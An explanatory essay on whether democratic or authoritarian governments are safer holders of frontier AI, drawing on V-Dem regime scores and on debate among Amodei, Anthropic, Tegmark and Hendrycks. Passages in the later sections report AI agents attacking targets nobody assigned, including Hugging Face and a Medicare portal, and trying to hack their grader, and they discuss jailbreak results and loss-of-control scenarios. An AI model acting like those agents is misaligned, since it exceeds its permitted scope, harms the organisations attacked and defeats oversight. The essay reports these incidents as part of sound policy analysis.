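# Democratic and authoritarian governments as holders of frontier AI

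## What it means for a government to hold frontier AI, and how regimes are classified

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Many AI companies and policymakers argue that these systems are safer under democratic governments than under authoritarian ones. Some critics would not trust any single government with them, even a democracy, and others think a strong central authority matters more than how a country chooses its leaders. Understanding this dispute requires knowing what it takes to control an AI system and how to tell one type of government from another.

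### Four things a government can control

A holder of frontier AI is anyone who can decide how a frontier system is used, whether through ownership, possession or legal power over the owner. This definition is deliberately broad and can include a ministry with statutory power over a model its staff have never used, or a thief who has a copy but no legal right to it. A government may control the weights, compute or skilled people, or have legal authority over use, and having one of these does not give it the others.

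Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, stored as a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing power can run the model, and the original owner cannot take the copy back. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. A data centre sits on a state's territory and draws power from a state's grid, so governments can find, license or seize it much more easily than a file.

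Skilled people are harder to hold, since they can resign or emigrate. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal observes that the ability to develop new models and the insight into their strengths and weaknesses are found mainly inside frontier companies. A government that seized a company's weights and machines might therefore still struggle to improve the system, or even to assess it. Legal authority over use is the power to permit, forbid or compel particular uses. A state can have a great deal of this authority without owning any chips, but only over companies within its reach.

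### Power over firms

The United States leads in frontier AI and China is second, in a field Segal calls bipolar. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how effectively linked AI chips work together, and China about 15 per cent. The United States attracts the most talented researchers, but China trains close to half of the top tier. These counts are more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. They also describe countries rather than governments, so a chip in an American company's data centre adds to the American share whether or not any official has a say in its use.

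The US government does not own the leading American models. Public money and public research drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but Segal identifies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation today. The federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private AI investment in the United States had passed $109 billion in 2024. Including defence spending would narrow the gap, but private investment would probably still be much larger.

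A government can exert power over an AI system it does not own, as the Pentagon did in a dispute with Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work, even as the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal reads the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. Both parties were holders of the model, since the Pentagon could use it as a customer and threaten its maker's business, while Anthropic owned it and could contest the terms of its use. Segal considers it an open question which of them should govern the technology.

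China's leading developers are companies too. Segal points to military-civil fusion, a plan Beijing has developed over the past decade to speed the flow of technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, to the People's Liberation Army. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires Chinese organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. American presidents can compel firms as well. For instance, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows them to put government orders ahead of a firm's other customers. Both governments therefore hold frontier AI mostly through their power over firms. They may differ in what limits that power, and such limits are a large part of what political scientists measure when they classify regimes.

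### The four regime types

Most governments now hold elections of some kind, so the text of a constitution is a poor guide to how a country works. Lührmann, Lindberg and Tannenberg (2017), in *Regimes In the World (RIW)*, start from this difficulty. In some countries elections make rulers at least somewhat accountable, and in others they are window dressing. Their answer was to sort countries by what happens in practice, using data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large research project with its institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. They published the scheme in 2018 as *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, and it has four types:

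- A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the chief executive. Lührmann and colleagues therefore also place here the countries that elect only a legislature.
- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for the chief executive, but they fall short of being free and fair, whether through irregularities, limits on opposition parties or curbs on speech and association.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and satisfactory freedom of expression and association, with weaker limits on the executive.
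- A liberal democracy meets the same electoral standard and adds effective judicial and legislative limits on the executive, protection of civil liberties and equality before the law.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies at the end of 2025. The world's population is split less evenly, with 7 per cent living in liberal democracies, 19 per cent in electoral democracies, 46 per cent in electoral autocracies and 28 per cent in closed autocracies.

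The boundaries between regime types are imprecise. Nord and colleagues mark countries that lie so close to a threshold that measurement error could put them on the other side, and once they allow for this, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. In a commentary in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints arbitrary and warn that countries in different categories may be quite similar. For example, Canada is classified as an electoral democracy and Italy as a liberal one, even though Canada scores higher on V-Dem's main index (0.74 to Italy's 0.64). This can happen because the categories are not simply ranges of that index.

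### How V-Dem builds the Liberal Democracy Index

The main index is the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with limits on the executive. It relies mostly on expert judgement. As V-Dem explains, anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but judging how far it does so requires knowledge of the country. Typically five experts rate each country for each year, often on a scale from 0 to 4.

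Experts differ in reliability and may score the same conditions differently. A statistical model therefore estimates how reliable each expert is and how each interprets the scale. It relies partly on experts who rate several countries and partly on many experts' ratings of the same invented cases. The model produces a best estimate and a range of probable values.

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) explains how these estimates are combined into an index. The electoral score has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage and freedom of expression. Half of the score is the product of all five. The other half is a weighted average in which clean elections, association and expression count for a quarter each, and elected officials and suffrage for an eighth each. The components are multiplied because failure in one can undermine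 the others. Universal suffrage, for example, means little if the count is fraudulent. The average lets strength in some components partly make up for weakness in others. Switzerland restricted suffrage before 1971, but people without the vote could still organise, strike and read independent newspapers, which people in Mussolini's Italy could not do.

The liberal part covers legislative limits on the executive, judicial limits on the executive, and civil liberties together with equality before the law. If E is the electoral score and L the liberal score, the index is:

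LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal score would receive exactly 0.5. For the United States in 2025, the electoral score (E) is 0.74 and the liberal score (L) is 0.75. Raising 0.74 to the power 1.585 gives about 0.62, and the three terms then add up to roughly 0.575, which matches the published 0.57, allowing for rounding. The formula gives limited credit for strong legal limits where elections are poor. Singapore's liberal score is 0.77, about the same as the American one, but its electoral score is 0.43, so its index value is only 0.36.

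V-Dem's published intervals hold 68 per cent of the probability, roughly one standard deviation either side of the estimate. V-Dem treats a difference between two scores as real when their intervals do not overlap, which is a looser test than one using the 95 per cent intervals that many readers will expect. The latest scores describe 2025. Experts reassess the conduct of elections only in election years, so the score for a year without an election partly reflects the previous vote.

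### Six countries on the scale

The table gives the 2025 values from Nord and colleagues for six countries. The ranges are the score plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Country | Regime type | Index | Range | Electoral part | Liberal part | Rank of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Liberal democracy | 0.88 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | 0.69 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 30 |
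| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 51 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 0.23–0.29 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 105 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 155 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 171 |

Neither of the two leading AI powers is a liberal democracy on this measure, although the United States was one until the 2025 scores. The two powers' scores are still more than half the scale apart. Britain and the United States have similar electoral scores and differ mostly in their liberal scores. Nord and colleagues mark both countries as close enough to the threshold that they could be liberal democracies. India's position is mainly due to its electoral score, which is well below its liberal score.

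Freedom House, an American organisation whose annual survey goes back to 1972, rates countries by adding up points. In its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), each country receives 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. No multiplied term penalises a country for a single weak area. The two category totals, weighted equally, determine whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted the scores and 28 expert advisers took part in the review. Lührmann and colleagues objected that the three labels do not show which Partly Free countries are democracies. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026) describes a separate test for this, in which an electoral democracy needs at least 7 points for its electoral process, 20 for political rights overall and 30 for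 civil liberties. V-Dem's scores are harder to reconstruct by hand but come with an estimate of their uncertainty.

### Three harms, and the question

A government can be an unsafe holder of frontier AI in several ways. It might use AI for repression at home, such as watching, censoring or intimidating its population. It might seek domination abroad through military force, cyberattacks or covert influence over other countries' politics. Or it might do harm through carelessness, by rushing a system into service, hiding its faults or guarding it badly, until the system does something that nobody ordered and nobody can stop. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the first two concerns, since surveillance can serve repression and autonomous weapons can serve domination. Carelessness needs no hostile intent, and Segal's remark that the leading labs understand their technology better than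 regulators do is a reason to take it seriously under any government.

A regime may be safer on one of these and not on another. Courts that protect citizens from surveillance may not protect people in other countries. A government that censors its own population might still impose strict tests on developers, perhaps out of the same wish for control. The Liberal Democracy Index is most directly relevant to repression because its components include civil liberties and limits on the executive. It has no component for conduct abroad or care in engineering, so any link between a high score and safety in those areas needs separate evidence.

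Does a government's regime type predict whether it will hold frontier AI safely, and if so, for how long? The answer could differ for the risks of repression, domination and carelessness. It could also change over time, because a regime type describes a country in a particular year, and the next government inherits the model weights, data centres and legal powers.

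## The case for a democratic lead

Several heads of AI companies and senior American officials want the United States and its allies to build the most capable systems first and to stay well ahead of China. They have made the case in essays, policy papers and congressional hearings since 2024, and it rests on four premises:

1. Frontier AI will shift economic and military power decisively towards whoever has the best systems.
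2. An authoritarian government with that advantage would use it to repress its own population and coerce other countries.
3. Democratic governments are safer holders, because voters can remove them and citizens can take them to court.
4. A clear lead would give democracies time to make AI safe and bargaining power over their rivals.

If all four hold, democracies should extend their lead and keep advanced chips away from authoritarian rivals. Supporters disagree about how fast to move and how much to trust their own governments.

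### How the argument developed

In *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, a Washington Post op-ed of July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that either the United States and its allies would spread the technology and its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench and expand their power. A month earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had put more emphasis on military power in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI far more capable than people to give the first country that built it a decisive advantage in war. He also argued that a comfortable lead would allow a country to slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage of development.

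Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a strategy for using the lead in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, deny it to adversaries and offer other countries a share of the benefits. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he added that members would share chips and chip-making equipment, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Countries with less in common with the founding democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards.

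Amodei cares so much about who leads because he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a data centre running the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, divided among tasks such as military strategy and making drones, with 10 million on each. In his analogy, a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He does not estimate how much military strength a lead of some months would give.

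In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei responded to two arguments that the danger is overstated. The first is that nuclear weapons would still deter conquest. He replied that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment to retaliate. The second is that defences will improve along with attacks. He replied that only comparably powerful AI could provide those defences, and that the leader's AI would help build its successor, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up.

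Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) turned these ideas into two scenarios. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028 and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese systems run in data centres around the world, and the Chinese military has a formidable AI-assisted cyber force. The paper gives no probabilities for them. In the paper, the outcome depends mostly on whether American policymakers tighten controls on chips and stop what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese labs use fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's outputs and train their own models on them.

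This view also has support outside the companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that compute would probably decide the competition and that China's best chips were falling further behind America's.

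### Repression at home and coercion abroad

Anthropic concentrates on China because it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs near the frontier. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) already uses AI to censor speech and hack foreign companies and governments. In Xinjiang, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress ethnic minorities. Such regimes are still limited by their dependence on human enforcers, and both Anthropic and Amodei expect powerful AI to remove that limit.

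This is the best documented part of the case, and it fits China's score of 0.04 on the Liberal Democracy Index. But an American lead would have only a limited effect on it. A government's power to watch its citizens depends on what its own systems can do, even if another country has better ones. If Chinese models trail by a year, Chinese police get a given capability a year later. Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China, and worries that rival powers could each repress their own populations even if none could conquer the others.

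A lead matters more for coercion abroad, where one side's attacks have to get past the other side's defences. Anthropic's main example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The company reports that Firefox's developers, who had access to the model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. The example comes from the company that sells the model, but it gives a fairly concrete idea of how much a lead of a few months can matter.

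In *The Race to What?*, an essay responding to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but objects that supporters of a democratic lead rarely define what it means to lead. A country can have the best model and still be behind in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in its institutions. Drones, for example, need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as AI. In his view, a lead matters when it is a specific difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other and lasts beyond the next model release.

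A gap in months between the best models is an incomplete measure of the power that supporters of a democratic lead have in mind. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, cites data showing that several Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement platform, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks. Anthropic partly concedes the point, since it treats domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience as fronts of the competition alongside model intelligence. It accepts that China could win overall with slightly weaker models if it put them to use faster.

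### The limits Amodei sets for democracies

Amodei's support for arming democracies is conditional. Among the actors he most fears might misuse AI to seize power, he ranked democracies with competitive AI industries second, after the CCP. Non-democratic countries with large data centres came third and AI companies, including his own, fourth. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence services from turning on the population. Because AI tools need so few people to operate them, a government might use them to get round those safeguards, some of which are already eroding. He compares democracies to an immune system, which is needed to fight disease but can attack the body.

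He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home altogether. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge because they have legitimate uses in defending a democracy. His greatest fear about them is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

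The rule is defined by what adversaries do, so it is little help with an abuse that a democracy invents first. Courts cannot simply apply it either. For example, Amodei himself thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of much of the population.

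Amodei therefore proposes new laws that would make autonomous weapons subject to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, perhaps with an off switch controlled by judges or a legal review panel. He would also ban their use inside the United States, stop agencies from buying personal data for bulk analysis, and give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons.

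With these conditions, Amodei is defending democracies that have adopted further restraints, but most of his proposals are not yet law. He also says that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from an amusing toy to his "country of geniuses" in that time. On his timetable, a democratic government could have this capability well before the restraints are in place.

### Are American developers more careful?

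Supporters also claim that American labs are less likely to do harm through carelessness. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, which used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

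The first figure is weak evidence of carelessness because it counts publications, and a lab may run tests without publishing them. Anthropic also gives no matching count for American labs, so readers cannot tell how large the difference is.

The jailbreak result is stronger, since it compares models on the same task and the gap is very large. But it covers only one Chinese model, which DeepSeek released in May 2025, and the tester belongs to one of the two competing governments. Anthropic says the pattern has continued. It cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse dangerous requests far more often than American frontier models did. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights openly, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The same is true of any American model released this way.

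These findings are reasonable evidence that leading American models have been better at refusing dangerous requests from users. They are much weaker evidence about regime type, because the difference might come from money, experience or a habit of releasing weights, and a study of two countries cannot separate these from the effects of elections and courts. Refusals also offer only limited protection against a state, since any government that has the weights, elected or not, can train the model to stop refusing.

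A model that refuses its users' worst requests may still act dangerously when left to work alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets nobody had given them, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Yet in the same essay, as quoted by Bauschard, he wrote that Chinese projects would run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". His own account of the summer of 2026 suggests that this contrast is too generous to American companies.

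### How far ahead is the United States?

Anthropic says the United States currently leads by "at least several months". The most detailed public comparison is *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It draws on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

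| Estimate | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about 7 months | average gap between public release dates |
| ChinaTalk | about 9 months | adds 2 months because American labs hold their best models back for longer |
| IFP, compute only | about 13 months | leading American labs have about 16 times the compute |
| ChinaTalk, without help from American advances | about 13–14 months | Epoch's gap plus what Chinese labs gain by following |
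| Anthropic's hope for 2028 | 12–24 months | tighter chip controls and less distillation |

Estimates of the present gap agree fairly well. IFP calculates that a 16-to-1 compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch finds in release dates. Evidence on distillation is scarce, though, and ChinaTalk notes that other estimates of its effect vary considerably.

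If American companies stopped Chinese labs from learning anything from their models, the estimated gap would grow to 13 or 14 months, near the bottom of the range Anthropic hopes for. Reaching the top of that range, 24 months, would require a much larger advantage in compute. If IFP's relation between compute and time held that far, a 24-month lead from compute alone would require a ratio of roughly 170 to 1. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that 24 months is a very ambitious target.

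The compute gap may well widen. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by the Chinese company Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Stopping Chinese labs from learning from American models looks harder. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that hiding a model's reasoning and flagging suspicious accounts may have cut the data harvested from the company by 90 to 99 per cent. But resellers still offer access through overseas proxies, and a model's actions while writing software remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Stolen secrets, published research and cheaper training data also help followers. A lead of 12 months by 2028 seems possible if most of the proposed measures work, but there is little evidence for a lead near 24 months.

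### What a lead would buy

Amodei has long argued that a close race is dangerous in itself. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead because the technology has so much economic and military value. A country with a clear lead could pause to fix a problem without falling behind.

By September 2026, Amodei was calling on companies to slow down the improvement of their models. The first step would be to embed independent evaluators in each company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with one another, followed by agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Bauschard, he also thought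 democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over China.

On the estimates above, the lead is about seven to nine months, too short to cover the year or two that Amodei wants. Either the lead must grow first or Chinese progress must slow as well.

ChinaTalk argues that if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would slow somewhat too, even without an agreement, because they make much of their progress by following American ones. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese labs would have six months less of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on AI-automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, democracies have more room to slow down than Amodei thinks. But the effect would weaken as the campaign against distillation succeeded, because Chinese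 labs that no longer learned from American models would not slow down when American labs did.

A lead in AI gives a government time to work on safety but does not oblige it to use the time that way. Kumari reports that in September 2026 President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development on the ground that the United States must keep its lead. A government that values the lead for its own sake may be unwilling to give up any of it for safety.

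Supporters also expect a lead to help in negotiations. Anthropic says talks with China on AI safety are most likely to be productive when the United States is far ahead, though it gives no past example. A lead could also provoke China. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were about to build human-level AI. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could make them think they were running out of time to act.

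The record so far is inconclusive. The Straits Times reported that the two governments were preparing talks on AI safety in September 2026, so a lead of well under a year had not prevented contact, but neither had it produced the agreements that Amodei considers hardest. According to Kumari's summary, Amodei thinks a ban on certain dangerous uses or joint testing for acute risks would be easier to reach than a limit on the overall pace of AI, where the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

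### The companies' interest in the argument

The companies that make this argument stand to profit from it. Tighter chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, a crackdown on distillation would protect its products, and a programme to promote American AI abroad would help it find customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. The Decoder, a news site, reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

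Other companies have used the argument for other purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its use to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Since then, companies have cited the race when asking for military contracts and lighter regulation.

The size of the gap and the record of repression in Xinjiang do not depend on who profits from citing them, so none of this makes the premises false. Karpf and Transformer also allow that some people making the argument may be sincere, and Anthropic has given up some business in keeping with its stated beliefs. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that it had stopped serving businesses with majority owners in China, wherever they operated, and that no other frontier company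 had done so.

A company's commercial interest affects how much weight to give its claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as a claim that its rivals are careless. It may also influence which policies the company leaves out of its recommendations. Anthropic's paper recommends several restrictions on Chinese labs and no new ones on American developers or the American government, although Amodei has proposed restrictions on both elsewhere.

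### Where the dispute turns

Critics such as Bauschard accept that AI will matter to national power and that democracies need to defend themselves against authoritarian rivals. They disagree with the argument's supporters about whether a lead as large as democracies could achieve would make anyone safer, which depends on how the leading government uses the time it gains.

The case depends even more on the premise about accountability. If elections and courts do not restrain a government that holds frontier AI, a democratic lead mainly changes whose citizens are in danger. Supporters have given this premise the least attention. Anthropic's paper discusses chips at length but simply states a belief that responsibility should rest with elected governments. The country it refers to fell out of V-Dem's liberal democracy category in the 2025 scores. Amodei, who goes furthest in defending the premise,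 also ranks democracies second on his list of threats.

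## The case against trusting any single government, democracies included

Amodei would arm democracies on condition that they accept new limits. Other writers doubt that any one government, elected or not, should have the commanding lead he wants. Some think nobody will be able to control the most powerful systems, so it hardly matters who builds them. Others fear that a race for the lead will cause the conflict its supporters hope to prevent. A more general worry is that courts, legislatures and other limits on power are what protect people, and being called a democracy is only a rough sign that a country has them.

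### A system that nobody controls has no holder

A system that acts against everyone's instructions has no holder, even if someone legally owns it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark used this point to argue against Amodei's plan for an "entente," a coalition of democracies.

Tegmark distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either crosses the finish line. He thought the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, was a suicide race because developers would probably build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. He argued that most AI safety work trained models not to say harmful things without changing what they were disposed to do. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model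 with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. On this view, both the American and Chinese governments would lose power whichever country built AGI first.

Bauschard finds a related problem in Amodei's writing. Amodei warns that autonomous AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he treats the same systems as obedient tools of existing states. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that is powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies.

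The risk of losing control of an AI system is a reason to be indifferent between governments only if control is almost certain to fail whoever builds the system. Suppose control fails with probability p, and having the better government as holder brings a benefit d if control holds. The choice of government is then worth (1 − p) × d, which is a hundredth of d if p is 0.99 and half of d if p is 0.5. This formula assumes that p is the same for every builder. If one developer's safeguards make failure less likely, that is another reason to care who builds the system.

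So the argument fails if control is even partly solvable, and Amodei thinks it is. He writes that trying to make the models of 2023 safe was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

The incidents of 2026 fit neither view perfectly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Yet the company still managed to pause its work and cancel a release, so it had some control, though poor. Those agents fell well short of what Tegmark fears, and a more capable system might be harder to stop.

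In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say the danger is greatest when AI research becomes fully automatic. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They consider loss of control highly likely if the process runs at full speed with today's safeguards, but think a slow and closely supervised version could eventually go ahead. Because the risk in their account depends heavily on pace, Tegmark's argument is more persuasive against racing than against preferring one government to another.

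Supporters of a democratic lead reply that a rival will not stop. If the United States held back and China did not, the uncontrolled system would arrive anyway, possibly from a less careful builder. Tegmark answers that no government wants to lose power to a machine, so each has a selfish reason to ban unsafe AI at home, just as it bans unsafe drugs and aircraft. Hendrycks and colleagues find voluntary restraint implausible because armies want the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Kumari reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", which gives Beijing grounds for suspicion too.

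Even so, the United States has a good deal of room to slow down without China's agreement. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces. This advantage would shrink if export controls failed, and it would be harder to use if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate.

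### When a lead looks like a threat

A democratic lead might also provoke the government it is meant to deter. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote a paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They ask what a state would do if it saw a rival racing towards superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. The state watching would fear for its survival in either case, so it would have a reason to wreck the project first.

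Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. An attacker would probably start with espionage and then try covert sabotage, for instance by bribing or blackmailing an insider to tamper with training data. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and in an extreme case fire missiles at the data centre. Defence would be difficult. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

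This is a strong objection to a democratic lead only if Chinese leaders would see the lead as a bid for domination and think an attack less dangerous than falling behind.

Some evidence suggests that people in China see American progress as a threat. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by saying that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's call for slower development as an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Neither remark shows what Chinese leaders would risk to prevent an American lead.

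Whether they would attack is much less certain, and the nuclear precedents are mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A missile strike on an American data centre would risk war with a nuclear power. Covert sabotage seems more plausible, and it might go unnoticed because training runs are unpredictable even without interference.

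The size of the lead also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance. They say superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, but they do not say how many months behind would be too many, so it is unclear whether the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would provoke an attack.

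They mainly oppose a government crash programme to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly, but they still want Western countries to compete. They support chip controls, domestic chip factories and easier immigration for AI scientists. In early 2025, according to Transformer, Wang had addressed a public message to the new president that read "America Must Win the AI War".

The case for a preventive attack, like the case for racing, assumes that AI would give whoever leads in it something close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* lists this among the hidden premises of the argument for racing. If AI cannot provide such an advantage, the United States has less to gain from leading, and China has less reason to fear a US lead.

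In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts Anthropic's expectation that new AI capabilities will change the military balance within weeks of release. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads at a similar speed, there is little reason to race or to attack. The comparison is less reassuring if AI speeds up its own development, which Amodei says has been happening since about the summer of 2026.

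An AI race can do harm even if nobody attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who cannot bear to lose will accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead only after calculations put the risk below that. Competition can push governments to take larger risks if they believe a lead would be decisive, even if it would not be.

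Anthropic favors a lead large enough to end a close race, and expects such a lead to make both caution and negotiation easier. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants. He says the controls might still be justified, but Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

A secure lead might well have the effects Anthropic expects. But the United States would first have to extend its lead to perhaps two years, and China would see this happening. Bauschard's fear that Chinese leaders would think they were running out of time to act applies mainly to that period.

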